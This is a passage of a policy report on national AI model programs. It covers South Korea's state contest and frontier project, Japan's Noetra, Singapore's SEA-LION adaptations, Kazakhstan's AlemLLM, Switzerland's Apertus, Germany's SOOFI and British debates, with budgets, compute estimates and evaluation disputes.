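Officials at first gave broad reasons for the subsidies. In May 2024 the economy minister, Ken Saito, justified SoftBank's subsidy on grounds of economic security and industrial competitiveness. A year later Takuya Watanabe, the METI official in charge of GENIAC, said Japan should not remain merely a "user" of generative AI, according to METI.

The case for Noetra is more specific. In the March 2026 plan, NEDO argued that factories will have to feed their own data into physical AI, and that Japan needs a domestic model to protect that data. Ryosei Akazawa, the minister who announced the selection, said Japan has unusual data on elderly care, disaster response, manufacturing and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). This is the strongest of the official arguments, because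 foreign developers can collect Japanese text from the web but not sensor readings from inside a Japanese factory.

NEDO also argued that if Japanese companies build on foreign models, foreign developers decide how much electricity Japanese AI consumes, which is a concern because Japan imports most of its energy. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (2026) reports that the money comes from Japan's green transition bonds, which makes the argument convenient as well as reasonable.

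NEDO's June 30 project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, mentions Japan's trade deficit in digital services, which exceeded ¥6 trillion in 2024. However, most of the deficit comes from cloud computing, advertising and ordinary software, which a robot model won't replace, and Noetra will have to import its chips.

Language matters more to the Digital Agency, which wants models suited to Japanese vocabulary, expressions and values. Foreign models have handled Japanese well since GPT-4, so the language argument for domestic models is now mostly about official style and cultural judgment.

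Three months before the US order on Anthropic's models, NEDO warned in the March plan that foreign governments might cut Japan off by applying their trade controls beyond their own borders. By June 30 it was citing doubts about continued supply. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, said that a change in foreign law could stop a production line that depends on a foreign model. Japan had recently faced similar pressure from China, which on June 29 banned exports of goods with military uses to another group of Japanese organizations.

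### SoftBank on both sides

SoftBank Corp.'s parent, SoftBank Group, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. By early 2026 it had invested or promised more than $60 billion, about ten times what the Japanese government plans to spend on Noetra. The two SoftBank companies have a joint venture with OpenAI that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses. SoftBank Corp. also owns the developer of Sarashina, will supply infrastructure to Noetra, and previously employed Tamba as an executive.

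Japanese models can complement OpenAI's. A manufacturer might use OpenAI's models for office work and a Japanese model for data that it won't send abroad. Similarly, SoftBank (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would switch to a Japan-developed model for running its mobile network so that it could use sensitive data securely. According to Asia Times, Noetra doesn't aim to compete with OpenAI's general-purpose models.

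SoftBank earns money when Japanese companies rely on OpenAI and when they worry about that reliance. Tamba's warnings about foreign models are partly a sales argument, as Mensch's are in France. SoftBank's two interests would conflict more directly if Noetra's first model, which is for language and reasoning, became good enough to replace OpenAI's in Japanese offices.

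## South Korea's state-run contest for a national model

South Korea's government chose its national AI developers through a public contest that eliminated the weakest companies about every six months. It could do so because several Korean companies already knew how to train large models. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a model trained mostly on Korean text with 204 billion parameters, somewhat more than GPT-3. LG AI Research, part of the LG industrial group, announced EXAONE in December 2021, which had 300 billion parameters and handled images as well as text. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) also lists the mobile operator SK Telecom among the companies that trained language models before ChatGPT.

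The state became much more active after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol the month before, so Choi Sang-mok was acting president. In February he announced that the government and private companies would obtain 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year, and his government proposed a competition to build a "World Best LLM." That same month DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea after the privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data, and several ministries blocked it on their computers. Korean officials saw from R1 that a latecomer could catch up, but they did not trust the product. In May parliament approved about 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) for the GPUs.

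Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June 2025 after promising 100 trillion won of public and private investment in AI. That month, his government launched the competition, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project.

### The rules

Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, each led by one company. The ministry turned down the others, including Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, and the telecommunications company KT. A sixth team joined later.

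| Lead company | Type of company | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Subsidiary of the search company | Out in January 2026 |
| NC AI | Subsidiary of a video game company | Out in January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies | Start-up | Joined in February 2026, out in August |
| LG AI Research | Research arm of an industrial group | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | Mobile operator | In the third round |
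| Upstage | Start-up | In the third round |

The goal was a Korean model that performed at least 95 percent as well as the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry wanted the teams to train from scratch and let other companies use the results commercially.

Initial support was 200 billion won (about $145 million), according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, from The Korea Times. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent 10 billion won on datasets for all five to share, including material from the National Archives and the patent office, and another 20 billion won on broadcast video. The government also offered each team about $1.4 million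 to recruit researchers abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues estimate the project's total budget at about $350 million.

The ministry planned to cut one team per round until two remained at the end of 2026, then give each winner 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. A contest spares officials from guessing at the start which developer is best, as India's had to. But it spreads chips over several teams during the early rounds, and elimination makes the losers look second-rate to the public.

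Choosing judges was also delicate because the industry is small. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had run LG AI Research until Lee appointed him, and the president's senior secretary for AI came from Naver. Naver's early exit suggests that such connections did not guarantee success.

### Naver's Chinese components

The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests), 35 for expert review and 25 for user testing. LG came first in all three parts, with a total of about 90 points out of 100. NC AI had the lowest total, so the ministry cut it. Naver had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it.

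The reason was that Naver had trained the language model but had taken already trained vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture or a sound into numbers the language model can process.

The rules had not clearly forbidden this. According to Kan and colleagues, the government settled its definition of independence only after the teams had submitted their models. A team could copy a foreign architecture (the design of the network), but it had to train every component from scratch. Naver answered that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry did not change its mind.

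Other teams had faced similar suspicions. In early January the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model, because some of the parameters looked alike. Upstage showed its training records to critics, and he apologized. SK Telecom had to answer questions about features that its model shared with DeepSeek's.

The ministry's definition is easier to defend as a test of skill than as protection against a cutoff. Alibaba could not have withdrawn encoders that Naver had already downloaded. However, a team that borrows a trained component has not shown it can make one, and the project existed largely to build that ability. The definition also does not cover the teams' dependence on American chips for training. Announcing the definition after the deadline was unfair to Naver, which might easily have complied if told earlier.

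SK Telecom's A.X K1 was the largest model of this round. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which it uses about 33 billion for each token. SK Telecom pre-trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in about 73 days. By the rule of thumb used for the Emirati models, that took

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about the same as the largest K2 Horizon model and roughly half as much as Falcon-180B.

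### Motif 3

With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry held an extra selection and added Motif Technologies in February. Motif, a year-old spin-off from the Korean AI software company Moreh, had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million. Its first model, trained in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

All four remaining teams published new models in July. LG had made K-EXAONE more than three times larger, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 had grown to 688 billion parameters. The models from the two start-ups, Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Open2, were less than half that size and did better on benchmarks. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index, ten points ahead of Upstage. The ministry said this put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. (The score comes from an older version of the index than the October 2026 scores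 given earlier for Mistral Large 4, so the two aren't comparable.)

Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time, ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and a model from Thinking Machines, an American start-up that had raised $2 billion. They estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

The ministry's own figures make this believable. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, quotes an official who estimated that 1,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months. That is roughly $6.80 per chip per hour. Motif had 768 B200s, so

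$15 million ÷ $6.80 ÷ 768 ≈ 2,900 hours

or about four months, which fits between Motif's selection in February and its release in July. The figure leaves out salaries, data and Motif's earlier work. It also comes close to all the money Motif had ever raised, so the company could hardly have paid for the chips itself. The government's support to teams in that half-year was also about 768 GPUs, which suggests that the state supplied most or all of them.

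Kan and colleagues conclude from this that any major country can afford to train a model close to the best open ones. The cost estimate supports that, but the contest shows that money and chips are not enough. LG and SK Telecom had far more resources than Motif but produced weaker models, at least by this measure.

### How Motif lost

On August 18, 2026, the ministry cut Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. It published more detailed scores two days later, after complaints about secrecy. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives them as follows:

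| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Highest | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Tests by the National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Review by ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
| Trials by 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| Trials by 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

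The ministry did not publish the teams' totals or full rankings, but it gave the gap between first and last place in each of the three main categories: 4 points for benchmarks, 2.4 for expert review and 5 for user testing. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif came first in benchmarks and last in expert review and user testing. Upstage advanced without leading any of the five parts.

The way the ministry converted the index scores hurt Motif. It seems to have divided each model's score by four, since 47 ÷ 4 is about 11.8. But even the world's best models score far below 100 on this index, so no team could come close to the full 25 points. The other three teams averaged about 35 on the index, so Motif's lead of 12 or 13 points over them shrank to about 3 points in the contest, less than the 5-point gap in user testing. Had the ministry given the best model all 25 points and scaled the others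 in proportion, Motif's average lead would have been almost 7 points, which might have been enough to save it.

The government's own tests did little to separate the teams. They covered mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. The average score was 87 percent of the maximum, and SK Telecom's winning score was only a third of a point above that average.

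Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called Motif's technology outstanding but said Motif had scored somewhat lower for usability and practical application. He said that no single part of the evaluation had decided the result and that the public's votes had not changed it. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry preferred LG for its reliability and risk management, SK Telecom for its existing large commercial deployments, and Upstage for connecting its model to the internet portal Daum and working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

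Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis investigated and found no sign of systematic memorization or overfitting. The ministry dismissed the complaint and did not count it against Motif.

### What the contest should reward

Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. They say a ten-point gap on the index usually marks a real step in ability, comparable to the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. They also object that the testers knew which company had made each model and might have favored famous names, and that expert criteria such as "future plans" suit large companies. They heard that some experts feared Motif's technology would leave Korea through foreign investors. That objection would be odd, because the contest requires every team to publish its work.

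The opposite view is that a national model is worth little if nobody uses it. After the first round, the ministry raised the expert points for wider impact from 10 to 15 because people had asked for more weight on practical use. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects experts' advice on the third round. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wanted models that suit Korean factories, language, culture and security needs, which a global benchmark cannot measure well. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if a foreign leaderboard counted for too much, the national budget would end up going toward raising scores on it. He proposed limiting it to 20 or 30 percent of the score, and the ministry had already set it at 25 percent.

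Lee's better suggestion was to measure usability with figures that others can reproduce, such as response time, the cost of running the model and how well it works with other software. Another expert pointed out that a tester's opinion may depend more on the interface than on the model. Both points apply to the part of the contest where the gap between teams was widest.

The ministry was right to care about use, but it chose a poor moment to judge it. A start-up with fewer than 30 people that had joined in February could not have built a customer base by July. A government can also create customers much more easily than skilled developers. South Korea was about to create them through a program called "AI for Everyone," for which the ministry proposed 250 billion won in 2027. The program offers the public chatbots and agents that run on Korean models, with capacity for ten million users a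 day. The government could have put the strongest model it had paid for into that program and seen whether people liked it.

Motif gets no special help after its elimination, although Ryu said it can apply to other public programs. Kan and colleagues think the company may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. Ryu later admitted that the contest had stigmatized the companies it eliminated, and said the government had accepted that risk because it had too few resources to support everyone.

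### Mythos and the cybersecurity model

By the summer of 2026, ministers were more worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos than about the contest. Mythos had shown in April that a model could find thousands of unknown software flaws, and in June a US order cut foreigners off from its successor, Mythos 5. On July 16, at a briefing chaired by President Lee, Bae announced that South Korea would develop its own cybersecurity model by year's end. In *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, Park (2026) links the announcement to the US restrictions.

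The plan is to fine-tune existing Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Government bodies will use the resulting model first, and private companies might get it in late 2026 or early 2027. Bae said such a model could identify a wide range of vulnerabilities, but he did not claim it would match Mythos. Fine-tuning can add security knowledge but can't make up for a much weaker base model. The Korean model could still be useful for checking code that a ministry or power company would never send to an American provider.

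A few days later, Bae said more broadly that he expected governments to tighten their control over frontier models, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026). "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he said. He added that the United States had moved from open models toward closed ones and that China might eventually do the same. Alibaba's recent move toward closed models gives some support to his view of China. If he is right, Korean companies can't count on Qwen or DeepSeek as a substitute for American models.

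He also explained that a model like Mythos would need about 10,000 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips, at a cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.4 billion). Korean developers were each receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs. He was still trying to persuade the finance officials in July, but by September 1 the cabinet had approved a budget proposal with almost exactly what he wanted.

### The frontier project

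The frontier project differs from the contest in almost every way:

| | Contest | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Government money | About $350 million in total | About 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in 2027 |
| Form of support | Loans of chips, shared data | Purchase of shares |
| Chips | About 1,000 B200s per team | 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Private contribution | No matching requirement | Roughly equal to the government's |
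| Goal | 95 percent of leading global models | Level with the top Chinese open models |

Most of the money, 3.85 trillion won in the budget proposal, is for chips, as 서 (2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is about $285,000 per GPU, so it probably also covers servers, networking and installation. Another 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. That is a tenth as much text as SK Telecom used for A.X K1, but at 0.8 won per token it should be much better than ordinary web pages.

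The government is buying shares so that the public can receive part of any profit. Ryu told journalists on October 2 that private investors would have to put in about as much as the state. He said the ministry had not decided whether the partners would set up a special company for the project or whether to allow foreign investors. Because the government is investing rather than only giving grants, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will have to review the finances.

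Ryu gave two reasons for the change of approach, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. First, he said, officials and companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase since the Mythos preview in April. Second, when the ministry asked the contestants whether extra GPUs for each of them would close the gap, they said the country would have to pool its resources. Their answer amounts to a judgment against the contest's design, though they also stand to gain from a much larger budget.

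The new project has about ten times the contest's budget but a more modest goal. Ryu said it would be unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies, and that a model close to the best Chinese open ones would already solve a great many problems, as 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. In October 2026, leading Chinese open models scored little more than half as high as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. The goal is sensible for the money, but it would probably not protect Korea from losing access to a model like Mythos, the danger ministers keep citing. In early September, Bae stressed that Korea needed a frontier model of its own to avoid becoming subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

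After the announcement, newspapers reported in late September that the ministry might cancel the third round. Bae denied it on Facebook and argued that many industries need cheaper, specialized models, not enormous ones. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the explanation that foreign AI had advanced faster than expected. He wrote that American and Chinese models had already been improving when the government designed the contest, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

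The third round is going ahead, and two finalists are now expected to be chosen in February 2027. The finalists can join the frontier project or keep their 1,000 GPUs and adapt their models to particular industries. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that both programs can last. He argues that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the contest's winners. Bae's answer holds for a factory that needs a small, fast model on its own machines, but that factory could also adapt a smaller version of the frontier model.

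Parliament has had trouble finding out how the government chose the project. At a hearing on October 6, after the government had put the money in its budget, an opposition member asked for the records of the decision. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the president's office and finance officials. He said it was still at the idea stage and that some of the minutes were not ready.

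The National Assembly passed that budget on December 2. It kept the science ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, 85 percent more than in 2026, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). The article puts the frontier project at 4.6 trillion won instead of 4.7 trillion, but this is probably a rounding difference and not a cut, because the chips and data total 4.65 trillion, which journalists have rounded both up and down. The government had planned to pay for the project through a new Future Response Fund. Parliament cut the fund's spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026), but apparently left the AI total unchanged.

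Korean companies are planning far more computing than the state. In July 2026, a $919 billion plan called for 8.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035, mostly from SK Group, SK Telecom's parent. SK has committed to two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems, or several hundred thousand GPUs. Kan and colleagues expect much of the total capacity to go to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the machines would at least be in Korea if the government wanted a larger training run. NVIDIA would still have to supply them, because the Korean chipmakers FuriosaAI and Rebellions are well behind it in both hardware and software.

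*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry intended to invite bids for the frontier project as soon as the budget passed and to choose the companies around February, when the contest's third round ends. Work should begin in March 2027. Ryu has promised a fair chance to start-ups and to companies outside the final two, so Motif could return. But private partners will together have to raise nearly 5 trillion won, about two hundred times what Motif had raised when it built the best Korean model. Motif would almost certainly need to partner with one of the large groups.

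## Smaller programs that adapt foreign models, train small ones or stop

Most governments can't spend the billions on AI that South Korea and Japan plan to. Those that want a national language model usually adapt a foreign one, although a growing number now train small ones of their own. In Germany, the best-known private developer stopped competing to build large models, and the government then paid a group of mostly public research institutes to build one.

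CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects. Only 25 disclose which existing model they build on, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but by mid-2026 CNAS found them in projects from six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE had used Alibaba's Qwen (the UAE for K2 Think), and Kazakhstan had worked with a smaller Chinese company, 01.AI.

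Another 21 projects train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS puts them at about 40 percent of all model projects, but 21 out of 63 is a third. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. CNAS thinks governments fund them because they fear losing access to foreign providers.

The share of infrastructure and model projects that disclose no foreign partner also rose, from 31 to 37 percent, after CNAS first published the index in April 2026. This is weak evidence of independence, because a project may have an undisclosed partner and almost all the projects need imported chips.

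### SEA-LION's changing base

AI Singapore, a national research program, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network). The government put S$70 million (about $51 million) into a national model program in December 2023. According to Computer Weekly, SEA-LION was started because models such as GPT-4 and Llama often struggled with the region's less-documented languages.

SEA-LION has changed its base model several times:

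| Version | Year | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2023 | None (trained from scratch) | AI Singapore |
| v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| v3 | 2024 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Google, Meta |
| v4 | 2025 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Google, Alibaba |
| v4.5 | 2026 | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba |
| v4.8 | 2026 | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA |

AI Singapore's first models had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It probably stopped training from scratch because Meta and Google were giving away much stronger models than it could afford to build.

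The move to Qwen attracted the most attention. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B covered 119 languages and dialects and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which made it a better starting point for a multilingual region. Alibaba helped with the training, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result. Together they added about 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent of the amount used to train Qwen3 originally. Alibaba Cloud said the new model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for the region's languages.

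Singapore used the Chinese model Qwen alongside American models. It was already using Gemma, and *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the Gemma version of SEA-LION received about 500 billion tokens of extra training in 11 languages. The Qwen version received a fifth as much, in seven languages that did not include Khmer or Lao. By early 2026 there were versions based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. In *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told Thian that the team would expand this "multi-architectural strategy."

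Using several base models protects Singapore if one supplier stops releasing open weights, which could happen. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach and that Meta's AI chief has said the company's Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form.

### What an adaptation costs

The technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) shows how cheap it has become to adapt a foreign model. AI Singapore took two Nemotron models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, and continued training them on a mixture of regional and English material. The regional material included instructions in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and sentence pairs translated in both directions between English and a local language. The rest was mostly mathematics, science and code, which helped the models keep their existing skills.

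This stage used 32 NVIDIA H200 chips for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger one:

32 × (114 + 187) ≈ 9,600 GPU-hours

At $4 an hour, that costs less than $40,000. The figure excludes salaries, data, failed experiments and a second training stage, in which each model generated answers and learned from a stronger model's token-by-token scores of them. Even so, a university department could afford the first stage.

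The smaller model's average score on SEA-HELM rose from 46.1 to 51.6, and the larger one's from 49.3 to 63.4, with especially large gains in Tamil and Burmese. The adapted 30-billion-parameter model therefore scored higher than the original 120-billion-parameter one. These results aren't independent, because AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM. But native speakers helped design the test, so it probably measures ability in Burmese better than a translated American exam would.

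The report also describes what adaptation can't fix. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Khmer users therefore face the extra cost and delay that Sarvam designed its tokenizer to avoid, and can fit much less text into a request. Adding regional words to the vocabulary, as Saudi researchers did with Arabic for ALLaM, would help, but AI Singapore postponed this because it would also require changing parts of the trained model. The first stage included no dedicated Filipino text, so any improvement in Filipino at that stage had to come from other languages.

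### AlemLLM and its Chinese partner

Kazakhstan also began with an American model. In December 2024, a research institute at Nazarbayev University released KazLLM, which it had adapted from Llama 3.1. The country's next national model, AlemLLM, followed in 2025 and was much larger, with 247 billion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion for each token.

According to CNAS, 01.AI gave Kazakhstan direct technical support for AlemLLM, which is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model. This is unusual because governments can adapt Llama or Qwen by downloading publicly available files, whereas Kazakhstan needed a particular company's cooperation. The resulting model was far larger than any that a Kazakh institution had trained.

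Kazakhstan's developers have published AlemLLM's weights, so 01.AI can't switch the model off. Updating it is a bigger problem because Kazakhstan can't count on 01.AI for a stronger base model. Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, said in early 2025 that his company would stop training very large models and build products on other companies' models, such as DeepSeek's. Kazakhstan could move to another open model, as Singapore has done repeatedly, but would then have to repeat the adaptation with its own engineers or find another partner.

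### Apertus

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text using Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips. About 40 percent of the text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak.

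Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open," has an Apache 2.0 license. Its developers published nearly everything needed to reproduce it: the weights, the training code, saved copies from different stages of training, and the software that assembles the training data. Most open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, come without their training data.

The developers also set stricter rules for that data than most companies do. Many websites have a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid. The Apertus team checked which sites now block AI crawlers and removed their pages, even from collections made years before the block. This removed less than a tenth of the English text. The team also filtered out personal information and toxic content. During training, it left a small share of the tokens out of the error calculation, which makes it harder for a model to memorize passages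 and repeat them word for word.

Apertus is modest in size, but its training was not small. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the larger version took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about two-thirds more training compute than Falcon-180B used, three times as much as the largest K2 Horizon model used, and roughly 2,600 times as much as the first stage of adapting the larger SEA-LION model used. It is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

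On common tests of knowledge and reasoning, Apertus 70B was roughly level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. It was weaker in mathematics and coding, partly because the team had not yet used the kind of reinforcement learning that made R1 good at them. The result is respectable for universities that voluntarily gave up some of their data, but Apertus was still well behind the best open models of 2025.

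CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the result does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino's officials need a lot of translation because the canton's official language is Italian, while most of Switzerland works in German or French.

This is a good example of a weaker model doing useful work, but a less convincing argument for training one from scratch. CNAS doesn't say whether the canton also fine-tuned Llama Scout, and if it didn't, some of the difference comes from fine-tuning. Confidentiality didn't require a Swiss model either, because Llama Scout has open weights and Ticino could have run it on its own machines instead of sending documents to a foreign company's servers. Apertus does add a record of its training data and a team in Switzerland that knows how to build the next version.

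### Aleph Alpha stops and SOOFI starts

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple engineer, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. By 2022 it had trained a family of models called Luminous, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and German politicians were presenting the company as the country's answer to OpenAI. It sold to public bodies as well as companies, and the state of Baden-Württemberg used its technology in a text assistant for civil servants.

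In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding from mainly German backers, including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of this was research money and expected orders, not investment in shares.

Less than a year later, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to match OpenAI. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business model to justify the investment. The company would concentrate on PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public agencies run AI, including models from other developers. It continued some research and released smaller models.

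His reasoning was sound for a private company. A model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train loses most of its commercial value once Meta or Alibaba publishes a better one for free. Customers will still pay someone to connect a model to their files, control who can see what, and meet legal requirements, whichever model they use. Mistral faced the same competition and made the opposite choice, but it had raised far more from investors.

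The German government began funding a replacement, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), in late 2025. The project brings together research organizations such as Fraunhofer and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence with two start-ups. The economy ministry gave it about €20 million to build an open model with around 100 billion parameters, using NVIDIA chips in a Deutsche Telekom data center in Munich.

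*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Germany among the countries that are training models from scratch and aiming for the frontier, but SOOFI's budget is too small for that goal. It is less than half of what Singapore set aside in 2023, although it is more than the $15 million that Kan and colleagues estimate for Motif 3's computing in South Korea. The SOOFI team could therefore build a good open model with its budget if it is as efficient as Motif's team.

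SOOFI's public funding means it doesn't have to earn a return, but Andrulis's other point still applies. German companies can already download capable models, so SOOFI will need to offer something those models lack, such as better German, clearer rights to the training data or assured maintenance.

### Britain has not decided

Britain has no national model and has not settled whether it needs one. The House of Lords Library notes that the country has not pursued an explicit strategy of digital sovereignty, but has tried to build capabilities in areas such as AI while cooperating with others.

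The UK government has mostly funded companies and computing. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On* describes a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies. In June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer pledged £400 million for sovereign computing, and ministers announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, along with money for chip design.

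The same October package includes a laboratory to detect biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That maximum is more than three times the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, allowed for some reliance on foreign technology when he said Britain can't "rely entirely on technology built overseas."

Cosine, a British start-up, has the most ambitious proposal. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Cosine describes Lumen as Britain's first sovereign frontier model. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and eight other organizations have signed memorandums of understanding to help shape it, but these don't commit them to buying it, and they can still buy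 American AI if they are dissatisfied with Lumen.

George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, suggests smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. He told *The Guardian* in October that Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission, as Stan (2026) recounts in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*. He accepts that the institute can't match the big laboratories' budgets.

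Two weeks later, the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* to lead this work, including "medium-scale pre-training." The salary is £96,000 to £115,000, far less than leading AI companies pay people with the same skills. Britain may find it harder to hire people to build a national model than to get the computers for it.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, warned in October that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

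### Useful tools or prestige projects

Critics of national models think much of the money is spent on prestige. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) calls a British equivalent of ChatGPT a mistake, because the country can't match American or Chinese spending and doesn't have to. It warns against "sinking public money into low-probability gambles." The institute proposes a public laboratory that would adapt open models for hospitals and government departments, prepare British datasets and maintain shared software.

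Supporters can point to real uses. *Sovereign Large Language Models* describes a Swedish hospital group testing a national model to summarize medical records, and reports that Bulgaria's BgGPT beat ChatGPT and Llama in some cases on Bulgarian school exams in late 2024. Thian describes migrant workers in Thailand using SEA-LION to understand legal disputes across borders. None of these tasks needs a frontier model. But most of the evidence comes from pilots or from the developers, who rarely publish how many people regularly use a national model or what those people would otherwise have used.

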